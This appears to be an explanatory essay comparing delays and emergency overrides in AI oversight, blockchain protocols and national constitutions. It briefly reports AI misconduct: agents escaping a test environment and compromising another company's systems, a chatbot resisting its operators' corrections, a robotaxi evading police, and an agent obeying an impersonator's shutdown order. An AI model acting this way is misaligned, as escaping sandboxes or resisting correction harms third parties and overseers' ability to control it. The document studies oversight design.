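# Waiting periods and emergency powers in AI oversight

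## What are waiting periods and emergency powers, and why do they conflict in AI oversight?

A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a decision takes effect, so that other people can examine the decision, contest it or avoid its effects. An emergency power is authority to act at once in a crisis, without the usual procedure. Institutions that have waiting periods tend to want emergency powers as well. Parliaments debate bills for months but let governments act overnight after an earthquake. Some blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party runs, use software called a timelock to delay every change to their code by a set number of days, but let a small committee act sooner. An emergency channel is the procedure that lets a decision skip the wait.

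AI oversight means checking what AI developers build and restraining it where necessary. The people who do it repeatedly decide whether to change safety rules, such as the test a model must pass before release or the list of requests it must refuse. They also decide whether a new model should be released, and whether a model already in use should lose some of its functions or go offline.

### Who decides

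Developers make many of these decisions themselves. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). The company set this waiting period for itself. Inside a company, the authority to decide may lie with an engineer on duty, the chief executive or the board.

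Governments also make these decisions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the best-known case, the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models. Members of Congress have since proposed more explicit powers. One bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would let the federal government block a model it considered unsafe. Regulators could also decide in advance, through the approval regulation discussed in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Under this approach, modelled on the US agencies for aviation, drugs and nuclear power, a developer would need a licence to develop and market a frontier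 system. An emergency power would then matter only for dangers that the licensing had missed.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also studied who stops harmful systems in practice. Two language models separately coded 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and Perez then adjudicated. Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents. In the other 241, the system was stopped by the company or another private institution (76), an agency or other executive body (58), a court (41), a platform or cloud provider (34), or a cut-off inside the system itself (32). For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The database holds only reported incidents and is unlikely to include stops that quietly averted harm, so the true share of systems that nothing stopped is probably lower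 than four in five. No one kind of body made most of the stops, so a rule written only for companies or only for ministers would miss many of them.

### Two errors

Oversight can fail when someone rushes through a bad change, by mistake or in bad faith. For example, a company might drop a safety test under commercial pressure, or a minister might shut down a harmless model because of a rumour. Oversight can also fail when someone stops a real harm too late. A waiting period guards against the first error but makes the second worse, because it delays good decisions as long as bad ones. An emergency channel allows a faster response to real harm but makes it easier to rush through a bad change.

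Perez illustrates both errors with the escalator, about the simplest machine that has a stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button beside them, and he died ten days later. But a needless press can throw people down the steps. For that reason, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons, and it put up prominent signs only after a rider had died in much the same way. Making a button more conspicuous leads to faster rescues but also more pranks.

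In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compared emergency responses to thefts and other attacks on blockchains according to who had the power to respond. A small group of keyholders contained the attack in a median of about 30 minutes. A council with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and a vote of the wider community took days to weeks. Requiring more people to agree adds checks against a bad decision, but reaching and persuading them takes time.

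An emergency power can also reduce trust even if no emergency ever comes. People trust a system less when they know that a committee can freeze their money, so Elem and Talmon count that loss from the day the power exists. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for running the Cardano blockchain, includes the same worry in its design questions, about a power that nobody has yet used. The worry is more serious when governments hold the power. Winter and Bullock (2026) want the US government to prepare for dangerous AI, but in *Radical Optionality* they deliberately did not recommend a broad expansion of emergency authority. Their example is a contract dispute in which, as they see it, the Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic. In a real emergency, a government might need the same actions that the department took or threatened,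 such as shutting a company out of defence supply chains or forcing it to modify a model.

This trade-off is only a tendency, and better information can ease it. A regulator that knows what a model can do needs less time to judge an alarm, and Winter and Bullock argue that a better-informed government can respond less heavily. Practice also helps. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

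### Five choices in an emergency channel

Much of the argument over AI "kill switches" is hard to follow because the people arguing have different switches in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want them while it remains unclear who pulls the trigger, what shuts off and when that is justified. Add duration and review, and an emergency channel comes down to five choices:

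1. Who may set it off?
2. On what finding? (The trigger is the condition that must hold, or the finding that somebody must make, before the power becomes available.)
3. With what scope, from a single account or feature up to a whole system?
4. For how long? A measure with an expiry ends on a set date unless somebody renews it.
5. Who reviews it afterwards, and can the reviewer undo it?

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, which Perez uses as an example, clearly illustrates an emergency power. Flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration acted on its own authority, without going to court. It relied on preliminary evidence available within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The order covered every 737 MAX that a US operator flew or that entered US airspace, though planes already in the air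 could continue to their next planned landing. It had no end date and lasted until November 2020, when the agency had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Courts can review such an order only once it is in force.

A strict rule on one choice can make up for a loose rule on another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build highly capable AI, would let any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk start a halt, but someone more senior would have to sign off on longer pauses. The project's board could make reversible decisions by simple majority but would need a supermajority for those it might not be able to undo. US environmental law lets the regulator issue its own emergency order where a lawsuit is impracticable, but for sixty days at most.

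An emergency power with a loosely defined scope is harder to correct later. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt of court because the injunction covered only the first ban. The district court's ruling against the department therefore did not get drilling restarted.

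### Halting a system, changing a rule, suspending the procedure

An emergency channel can permit any of three acts, and the word "emergency" makes them easy to run together.

Halting a system stops it from doing something without changing the rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two practical forms of halt. An AI company can revoke or restrict access to its model, and a provider of computing power can suspend the hardware the model would need to run. A halt can itself do damage. A chemical plant that loses power abruptly may release gas that the running process had contained, so Perez treats an orderly shutdown as a separate and harder problem than a quick one. In most cases, though, somebody can lift a halt and put things back roughly as they were.

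Changing a rule during a crisis also changes what is allowed after the crisis has passed. Some designs allow such changes to be made quickly. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a technical body could quickly change definitions and methods of implementation, subject to a slower review afterward and a veto by the treaty's executive council. Changes to the treaty's purposes or governing structure would need a formal amendment.

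Suspending the procedure for changing rules is the most far-reaching emergency power, because it removes the waiting period for any rule change that follows. US agencies must normally publish a draft rule and take public comments before the rule binds anyone. Winter and Bullock point out that letting an agency waive this step helps it keep up with the technology but also removes one of the public's chances to object. An official could find such a waiver useful even when no AI system is dangerous or running.

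### A 14-day wait and a flaw on day 2

A hypothetical company sells access to an AI model. A filter blocks requests for help with hacking, but the company's safety rules let staff switch it off for customers who prove they are security professionals. Any change to the rules takes effect 14 days after the company approves it, during which staff and outside testers can read it and object. On day 0, the company approves a stricter identity check as a routine update. On day 2, an engineer discovers that the existing check accepts forged documents and that impostors are using the unfiltered model to write attack code.

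The remedy exists, and it is twelve days away. What the company can do in the meantime depends on which emergency channel it has.

| Emergency channel | What the company can do on day 2 | What remains wrong | What a dishonest insider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty may suspend individual accounts for 72 hours | Cut off the strangers it has spotted | New forgeries still get through | Suspend an outside tester who is about to report a problem |
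| The head of security and one colleague may switch off a feature for 7 days | Turn off unfiltered use for everyone | Honest defenders lose their tool, and the halt ends on day 9, five days before the new check starts | Disable a customer's defences during an attack |
| The chief executive may take the model offline | Stop all use | Every customer loses the service over a flaw in one feature | Hold the whole service hostage in a quarrel with the board |
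| A safety committee may bring an approved rule into force early | Start the new identity check at once | Nobody has finished examining the new check | Get a weaker rule approved, declare an emergency, and start it before critics have read it |
| The board may suspend the waiting period for 30 days | Start the new check and rewrite any other rule | Every safety rule is open to change for a month | Abolish the later review and extend the suspension, all in one afternoon |

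The second channel, renewed once, would get this company past day 14 without changing any rule, but customers who have done nothing wrong would lose the tool for nearly two weeks. The fourth channel would serve those customers much better, but it is also the first in the table that gives a dishonest insider something lasting. A wrongful suspension hurts somebody and then ends, while a weakened rule stays in force until people notice it and go through the procedure to change it back.

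One fix is to let the committee put a rule into effect early only if the rule makes things stricter. That helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as stricter. A tougher identity check keeps out forgers, but its drafters could also write it to keep out independent testers.

None of the five channels protects against a false finding. An insider can abuse one by reporting a flaw that does not exist or exaggerating a small one, and the urgency that justifies skipping the wait also discourages colleagues from checking the report. An outsider can be the abuser too. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges, because it never checked who was giving the order.

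### Where the evidence comes from

Three fields have experience with this problem, and each has strengths the others lack. Blockchains provide logged timings. Elem and Talmon collected 705 attacks and failures from 2016 to 2026 and could verify the timing, deciding body and result of 52 interventions. In one of their cases, an attack on the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024 was logged as starting at 15:46 and contained on all affected networks by 17:40. But only five of the 52 interventions went through a community vote, and the harm in nearly all of them was stolen money, which people can count and sometimes recover.

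Constitutional history provides a long record of how emergency powers are used. Republican Rome appointed dictators for emergencies, and Israel has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948. Blockchains are too new to show what happens to a temporary power after seventy years. However, constitutional history offers little guidance on decisions that people must make within minutes.

Recent incidents at AI companies are the most relevant to the question, but there are still few of them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In AI incidents, the system itself may also work against attempts to stop it, a difficulty with no real counterpart in the other two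 fields. Perez counted two such cases among the 1,213: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

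## How do blockchain protocols combine a fixed delay with an emergency override?

Blockchain services run on smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. A protocol is a set of these programs that provides one service, such as lending. Anyone who can replace the code can take the money, so protocols restrict this power more tightly than any other. Many protocols give it to the holders of a governance token, which works roughly like a voting share. These voters make up a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, and a timelock usually delays the code changes they approve.

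### From proposal to execution

Someone with enough votes proposes a change, attaching the exact instructions that the contracts will run and a description in ordinary language. If token holders vote to approve it, anyone can queue the proposal, which records the instructions in the timelock along with the earliest time at which they may run. From that time, anyone can execute the instructions, unless somebody with the power to cancel has removed them from the queue. Voters can shorten the delay only through another proposal, which is itself subject to the existing delay.

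The wait lasts two days at ENS, a protocol that gives readable names to blockchain addresses. It is much longer on Arbitrum One, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain to make transactions cheaper. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* recommends a week of public discussion and then a week-long trial poll. The formal proposal is open for three days before a 14-day vote, which is extended by up to two days if the proposal reaches its quorum (the minimum turnout) only at the last moment. A change to the network's software then waits eight days on Arbitrum, about a week for a message to reach Ethereum, and three more days there. The sequence takes at least 42 days from the start of the trial poll, including about 18 after the vote.

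Those 18 days give people time to spot a mistake or a trick. They also give anyone who dislikes the change time to leave, and Arbitrum's timetable follows from this second purpose. Objectors who lose the vote can start withdrawing their money during the eight days. A withdrawal to Ethereum takes about a week because others may challenge it, so the last three days let people who have left collect their funds before the new code takes effect. AI oversight offers only a weak version of this exit. A customer can stop using a model whose safety rules have changed, but people whom other users might harm with it cannot avoid the risk by leaving.

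### What the wait needs in order to work

A delay protects people only if outsiders learn of the change, someone competent reads it, and someone can stop it. All three conditions seem to have held in a small case from August 2026. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said its monitoring had detected a suspicious proposal in another DAO with fewer than 48 hours left. The proposal appeared to offer access to a treasury of about $1.2 million, and the DAO's requirements for submitting proposals were fairly low. The account of Binance's success comes from Binance itself. Even so, the protection depended on an outside firm with good monitoring, which a DAO cannot count on having.

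In May 2023, an attacker took voting control of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The attacker submitted a proposal and described it as a repeat of one that voters had already approved, but it contained an extra function that let its author erase the proposal's program and put a different one at the same address. After voters passed the proposal, the attacker replaced the program with one that gave the attacker more votes than all the honest voters combined. The waiting period ran its full length without anyone raising the alarm. Voters regained control only because the attacker later proposed returning it.

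The timelock had fixed the program's address but not its contents, so the contracts ran different code from the code people had read. A regulator would have the same problem if it tested one version of a model and could not check which version the company released.

### When the repair has to wait

In late September 2021, the lending protocol Compound installed an upgrade with a bug. The protocol rewarded its users with its own token, and the bug let some of them claim far more than they had earned. The upgrade had gone through a vote and a timelock without anyone catching the mistake, and the fix had to go through the same process. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, told users that there were no administrative controls for switching the payments off and that any change would take seven days.

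Compound's emergency pause covered lending functions but not rewards. While the repair waited, someone called a public function that moved more tokens into the faulty contract, and people received tens of millions of dollars' worth that they had no right to. Leshner could only ask them to return the tokens, and some did. The company in the previous section also faced a wait, with its approved remedy twelve days away, but it could have switched off the feature in the meantime.

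A public queue is even more of a problem when the flaw is still secret, because attackers can learn where to look from the proposed repair. This is one reason to let a small group install urgent repairs without notice.

An override does not help against every attack. The lending protocol Euler had none in March 2023, when an attacker drained it of $197 million. Elem and Talmon present this as a case in which Euler's governance was too slow and the money had to be recovered through negotiation. But they also note that attacks using "flash loans", which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction, end almost as soon as they begin. The attack on Euler used flash loans, so a committee with a pause button might have saved some of the money or none of it.

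### When the override is the way in

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, let a two-thirds majority pass an emergency proposal after one day instead of the usual week or so. The protocol counted votes at the moment of execution and gave full weight to tokens deposited seconds earlier. Someone could therefore borrow enough to hold a two-thirds majority, pass any proposal, and repay the loan, all in one transaction. An attacker did this in April 2022, and Elem and Talmon list the incident at $182 million.

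Arbitrum counts each voter's tokens once, three days after the formal proposal appears and before voting begins, so borrowing tokens for an instant at the end of the vote adds no voting power. A large buyer could still take control, but would have to put real money at risk in public.

Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana blockchain, had given administrative powers to a security council, so the attacker who robbed it in April 2026 did not need votes. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes the project's announcement that an intruder had rapidly taken over those powers and stolen about $280 million. Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people rather than exploited a flaw in the code.

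According to an analysis from Four Pillars, any two of the council's five signatures were enough to act, and the attacker had two transactions signed in advance. A Solana feature kept them valid until someone sent them. About a minute after Drift's team made a routine test withdrawal, the attacker sent both. The first proposed a new administrator and recorded one approval. The second added another approval and executed the change immediately, because the timelock was set to zero seconds. A delay of even a few hours would have made the new administrator's address public before the change took effect, but this would have helped only if someone had been watching and could cancel the change.

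MakerDAO, a lending protocol since renamed Sky, has held urgent votes over both an obvious emergency and a disputed one. It held the first in March 2023, when USDC, a token backed by dollars, fell below a dollar and threatened the protocol's reserves. In February 2025, it held another vote outside the usual schedule to loosen the terms for borrowing against its governance token. Supporters, including the founder, Rune Christensen, said the change would block a hostile takeover. Critics replied that nobody had shown that a takeover was under way, and that the new terms suited large holders who had already borrowed. The vote passed without forged signatures or rented votes, but the people who declared the emergency could also vote on the remedy, and no outside body had to confirm that there was an emergency.

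MakerDAO once had a far more drastic override, the Emergency Shutdown Module. If token holders deposited enough tokens, which they would never get back, the module closed the entire protocol and returned the collateral to users. Sky has retired it. Elem and Talmon say such a device is hard to keep because somebody might trigger it maliciously and because unwinding everyone's positions would take enormous coordination. Losing the deposit was a deterrent, but an attacker who stood to gain more than that from the shutdown could still profit. Elem and Talmon found that no major protocol has ever carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis.

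### Overrides with a narrow job

By 2024, ENS voters knew that an attacker might take over their DAO. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, proposed a safeguard and explained that the treasury kept growing while fewer token holders assigned their votes to anyone active. An attacker could buy control for less than the treasury was worth, and in December 2023 might have made up to three times the amount spent. The two-day timelock offered little protection because the DAO could cancel a queued proposal only by passing another one, and the second vote would come too late. As a stopgap, ENS had assigned 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote "against".

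ENS then created a council of eight, any four of whom can cancel a queued proposal. The council cannot propose or amend anything. The timelock's standard permission for cancelling also lets its holder queue new proposals, so if the council had held it directly, a thief with four members' keys could have used it to rob the treasury. ENS instead gave the permission to a small contract that can only cancel proposals and that only the council can call.

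The council's trigger is loose by comparison. Members may act against proposals that violate the ENS constitution, have malicious intent, benefit only an attacker, or come from voters with a financial reason to harm the organisation. According to the proposal, this list is not exhaustive and the rest depends on trust in the members. ENS can tolerate a loose trigger because wrongful cancellations do limited damage. In the proposal's worst case, a captured council cancels everything, including the vote to abolish it, which paralyses ENS but leaves its money intact.

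Expiry also limits how long the paralysis can last. Two years after the council's contract went live, anyone may call a function that permanently ends the council's power. ENS DAO gives a timestamp for this that corresponds to 24 July 2026. The power does not lapse until someone makes the call, but the call needs no vote and the council cannot veto it. The date does not depend on whether ENS has fixed the problem, so anyone could remove the protection even if few holders have assigned their votes by then.

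Other protocols rely on a pause guardian, a person or committee that can switch functions off. Compound's guardian can pause lending functions, but only a vote of token holders can restart them, so a guardian who overreacts cannot also decide when service resumes. At the lending protocol Aave, guardians can pause one market or all of them, and their authority has a time limit. The emergency committee of the exchange protocol Curve can stop paying out new tokens and pause a reserve that supports Curve's currency, but it cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals.

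Some protocols give different powers to groups of different sizes. Liqwid, a lending protocol, voted in March 2024 to let its core team halt its markets with a single signature, within 5 to 15 minutes, if price data failed. It also has a pause guardian that needs four signatures. Liqwid limited the single signature to a type of failure that others can check against outside prices.

### Balancer and the pools that nobody could pause

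On 3 November 2025 an attacker began using a rounding error to empty Balancer, an exchange protocol in which users pool their tokens for others to trade against. According to the developers' statement, as reported by ForkLog, Balancer settled some trades only at the end of a batch, and a coding mistake let a pool's holdings drop below a critical minimum before then. The code also rounded amounts down in certain trades. The small discrepancies added up until the attacker could distort a pool's balances and withdraw the difference.

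The flaw affected v5 and v6 of the same type of pool. Each pool could be paused in an emergency only during a fixed period after its creation, called the pause window. This limit was meant to reassure users that once the window closed, nobody, including Balancer, could freeze their money.

According to Rekt's *Balancer*, an account on a site that chronicles cryptocurrency thefts, automatic controls from the security firm Hypernative had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and all the v6 pools that Balancer could pause had stopped one minute later. The team also disabled the contract that created vulnerable pools and switched on a recovery mode. But the v5 pools had been running for years and their pause windows had expired, so the team could not pause them as the attacker moved from one to the next across nine networks. Balancer's post-mortem, which Elem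 and Talmon cite, put the theft at $94.8 million and the amount recovered or protected at $45.7 million.

This is about as close to a controlled experiment as the subject offers. The same attacker exploited the same bug in both groups of pools on the same day, but only one group could be paused. The groups also differed in other ways, since v6 was newer and the pools held different amounts, and even the v6 pools lost some funds before the pause took effect. Still, the developers said that v5 took the main losses and that the automatic pause spared v6 from extensive ones. The older code was vulnerable even though it had run for years without trouble.

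Other organisations now had to stop the attacker, and their overrides varied widely in scope. The validators of the Berachain network, the computer operators who approve its transactions, halted the whole chain, including every application that had nothing to do with Balancer. Sonic Labs instead froze individual addresses within two hours. But the attacker had signed permissions that let a different, unfrozen address move the tokens, and got away with 78.5% of the stolen money on that network. On Gnosis Chain, a board stopped major tokens from leaving, and in December the community approved a rewrite of the chain's records that recovered $9.4 million.

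StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen, had the most precise response. A committee of seven destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address that StakeWise's DAO controlled, recovering $20.7 million. The StakeWise team seems to have recognized that this power would alarm token holders, because it afterwards started a vote to give the power up.

Elem and Talmon conclude from the v5 pools that the right to pause should expire only when a protocol reaches a security milestone, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period in which paid bug-hunters find nothing critical. This rule would have kept the v5 pools pausable for longer. It also gives the people who can pause the protocol a say in when they lose that power, unless someone else judges whether the protocol has reached the milestone. Balancer's later design, V3, gives emergency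 powers to a committee with a defined mandate.

### Arbitrum's council

Arbitrum's security council has twelve members, and its override is much broader than the one at ENS. Nine of them acting together can install any software on the network with no delay. The constitution offers three ways to change the code:

| Route | Who must approve | Wait after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by token holders | More votes for than against, with a quorum of 150 to 450 million tokens | About 18 days |
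| Routine action by the council | 9 of 12 members | About 18 days |
| Emergency action by the council | 9 of 12 members | None |

Routine council actions at Arbitrum DAO once needed fewer signatures than they do now. The DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) asked voters whether to require more signatures, lengthen the delay, or do both. It argued that a longer delay would give users more time to leave if they did not want an upgrade. In the preliminary poll, nearly 84% of the votes went to more signatures alone, 15% to both, and under 1% to a longer delay alone.

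Since that change, the same nine people can take either of the council's routes. The choice between them depends only on whether the council itself finds that a "true security emergency" exists. The constitution gives the example of a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise a chain. It also says that software enforces only some of its rules. No program can check whether a true security emergency exists.

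The safeguards therefore mostly concern who sits on the council. Token holders elect half the council at a time, for terms of about two years. No organisation should have more than three of the twelve members, since four could block any action by refusing to sign. Token holders can remove a member early with a five-sixths majority on a sufficient turnout. They can also abolish the emergency power, but that would take the usual 42 days, during which the council could still use it. Repeating the Drift attack here would require nine signatures instead of two, but an attacker who obtained them would face no delay.

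After each emergency action the council must publish a full report on what it did and why. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* lists this as a personal duty of every member and says they are also expected to take part in security drills. Two of the reports cover fixes to ordinary bugs. The foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records an upgrade that members completed just over two hours after the foundation alerted them on 13 October. Its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a repair in May 2026 that took almost three days and fixed a fault in a timelock itself. A function in the timelock could cancel the permission through which approved proposals entered the queue. If Arbitrum's bridge to Ethereum had lost that permission, voters could have kept approving changes, but those changes could not have taken effect by the normal route.

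### Freezing a thief's money

In April 2026 the council used its power to move stolen funds rather than to fix a bug in Arbitrum. An address on Arbitrum held 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71.1 million, from a $292 million theft from a separate project, Kelp DAO. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council added a temporary function to the contract that carries messages from Ethereum, used it to order a transfer as if the thief had sent it, and then restored the original contract, all in one indivisible operation. The ether went to an address from which only Arbitrum's voters could release it. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, the council had "input from law enforcement" about the thief's identity and said that it had not affected other users.

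Most people who replied to the foundation's post were grateful, though several were also uneasy. One of them, Robby Greenfield, called it the right decision but pointed out that the temporary function could have impersonated any address. Others asked the council to publish criteria for such actions, including who may request one and how soon a vote must follow. They were right to question the trigger, because the constitution's example of an emergency is a weakness in Arbitrum's own chain, which was working properly. The post describes the method in detail but gives little explanation of why this theft qualified. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* called the decision surprising and perhaps controversial, since the council had moved the money without the thief's private key. Half the council came up for election soon afterwards, and The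 Defiant's *Arbitrum DAO Elects Six New Security Council Members Amid Ongoing Kelp Fallout* reports the result.

Releasing the money was much slower than freezing it. On 1 May a federal court in New York barred the DAO from moving the ether. Unchained reports that families with more than $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea had claimed it, arguing that North Korean hackers had stolen it and it was therefore North Korean property. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* reports that voters still approved the release in a preliminary poll, with the formal vote and the waiting periods yet to come. The court later let the ether go to Aave, the lending protocol left with much of the bad debt, but according to index.vn the restraint still applied to the ether there and the judge had not yet decided who had the better claim.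 The council had shown that it was possible to control the funds, which gave the creditors someone to take to court.

The council froze funds again six months later, after hackers robbed Binance. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* dates the theft to 29 October 2026. By the next morning, Hong Kong time, the council had frozen 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's governance tokens. Those tokens amount to almost half the minimum quorum for changing the network's software, so the freeze may also have kept the hackers from voting on how Arbitrum is run.

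*幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November and estimated that the procedure would take about 49 days. Binance also offered to cover the council members' legal liability without limit. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by early December votes in favour had reached 160.6 million tokens, above the required 150 million. Binance is a rich company with a well-documented loss and could bear the delay. A holder whose money the council froze by mistake would face the same seven-week wait, and would first have to find someone with a million votes to put the proposal forward.

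## How do constitutions allow fast action without giving up slow change?

Arbitrum's council can use the same nine signatures to stop something dangerous or to change the rules. National constitutions usually keep these powers separate. A government facing an invasion may gain wide powers within hours, but changing the constitution takes months or years. Some countries forbid changing it during the emergency.

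### Why amendments have to wait

A legislature that could amend the constitution as easily as it passes a tax bill could remove any limit on its own power. Most democracies therefore make amendments harder, slower or both. Denmark's parliament must pass an amendment, face an election, pass the same text again and then put it to a referendum. Sweden requires two votes with an election between them, and parliament must normally receive the proposal at least nine months before that election. A parliamentary committee can waive the nine months if five sixths of its members agree.

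During an ordinary waiting period, the people who made a decision stay in charge, so objectors have to persuade them, whereas an election lets voters replace them. The drafters of Finland's first constitution, written between 1917 and 1919, wanted both time to study a proposal and a chance to appeal to the people.

Delaying an amendment until after an election is a fairly crude protection. Voters choose a parliament mainly because of taxes, jobs or health care, and may hardly notice the pending amendment. A bad amendment with steady support will still pass eventually. The delay mostly stops changes that depend on a passing mood or a majority about to lose power.

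### Finland's way around the wait

The *Constitution of Finland* (1999), in the Ministry of Justice's translation, sets out the amendment procedure in section 73. A committee reports on the bill, and parliament settles its contents in a first reading. At the second reading, at least three days later, a simple majority can vote to leave the bill pending until the first session after the next election. The new parliament must then either reject the bill or pass it, without changing its substance, by two thirds of the votes cast.

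The sitting parliament can skip the wait if five sixths of the votes cast declare the bill urgent, and can then pass it, again by two thirds. Even if all 200 members vote, 34 opponents can keep a bill waiting so that voters have a chance to intervene, although defeating it would take 67.

The constitution does not define "urgent", so the vote alone determines what qualifies. A governing coalition rarely holds five sixths of the seats, so, unlike Arbitrum's council, it normally has to convince some opponents.

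Parliament used this route in 2018 to amend section 10, which protects the secrecy of communications. The section already allowed restrictions for purposes such as criminal investigations and security checks. The amendment also allowed them for gathering intelligence on military activities and other serious threats to national security. Under the normal procedure, the amendment and the intelligence laws that depended on it would have had to wait for the parliament elected in April 2019. Instead, the outgoing parliament passed both.

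Finland used its emergency procedure to permanently change a basic right at a time when the country was not under attack. The required five-sixths majority counts in the amendment's favour, since the governing parties could not have passed it alone. But the size of the vote does not show whether members had thought the change through or acted out of fear.

Finland has a separate rule for crises, Section 23 of its constitution, which allows temporary exceptions to fundamental rights during an armed attack or another serious threat to the nation that the law specifies. The exceptions must be necessary and must respect Finland's human rights obligations. If the government makes them by decree, it must submit the decree to parliament without delay, and parliament may decide whether it remains valid. The government can therefore respond to an attack without amending the constitution.

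Under Section 73 of Finland's constitution, Parliament can also pass a law that conflicts with the constitution without changing the constitution's text, as long as it follows the amendment procedure. Finnish lawyers call this making a hole in the constitution. An ordinary majority can later repeal the law, so the exception is easier to end than to create.

Some countries go further and stop anyone from using a crisis to rewrite the constitution. Spain forbids starting an amendment in wartime or during a declared state of alarm, exception or siege. If Germany comes under attack and its parliament cannot meet, a joint committee of the two chambers can legislate in its place, but it cannot amend the constitution. The company board in the earlier 14-day example had no such limit.

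### Who declares the emergency, and who gets the power

The Roman Republic separated the role of declaring an emergency from the role of exercising emergency powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so if he agreed that there was an emergency, he had to hand power to somebody else. This gave him a reason to resist unless the danger was serious.

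The dictator had vast military and police powers, including the power of life and death. But he depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil lawsuits and had no authority to start an offensive war. He served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. Romans appointed about ninety dictators in the three hundred years of the office, and according to Ackerman none stayed past the limit. (Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title on very different terms.)

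The dictator's job was to deal with a particular danger and then restore normal government. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, emphasized this in *Dictatorship* (1921). He distinguished a dictator who suspends the law to defend an existing constitution from one who uses unlimited power to create a new one.

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino built on the Roman example in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), a typology of emergency powers. They asked whether the person who declares an emergency also gains power from it. In Rome, that person did not. Under article 16 of the French constitution, the president both declares the emergency and takes the extra powers. Many other constitutions fall in between, requiring the legislature to approve the emergency before the government acts.

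Ferejohn and Pasquino also distinguished between two ways to grant emergency powers. A constitution can contain separate rules for emergencies, as Rome's unwritten one did, or the legislature can pass an ordinary statute that gives the government special powers for a while. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90 percent of constitutions have explicit emergency provisions. Yet Ferejohn and Pasquino found that established democracies had rarely used theirs since the Second World War, relying on statutes instead.

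A legislature can fit an emergency statute to the crisis at hand, and courts can review it like any other law. But a special power granted by an ordinary statute can become a lasting part of ordinary law, where nothing marks it as an exception.

### Ackerman's rising majority

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote his essay in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most emergency clauses assume a threat to the state's survival, but he thought terrorists could kill huge numbers of people without being able to replace the government of an established democracy. He worried that each attack would cause panic and politicians would exploit it to restrict freedom permanently. He wanted to let governments reassure the public with strong measures, chiefly detaining suspects without the usual evidence, while making those measures hard to keep in place.

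His main device, which he called the "supermajoritarian escalator", was a rule that each renewal of the emergency needs a larger share of the votes than the last. The last column below shows how many opponents it would take to end the emergency in a 100-member legislature if everyone voted.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Support needed | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive acts alone | Up to one week if the legislature is sitting, otherwise two | None | None |
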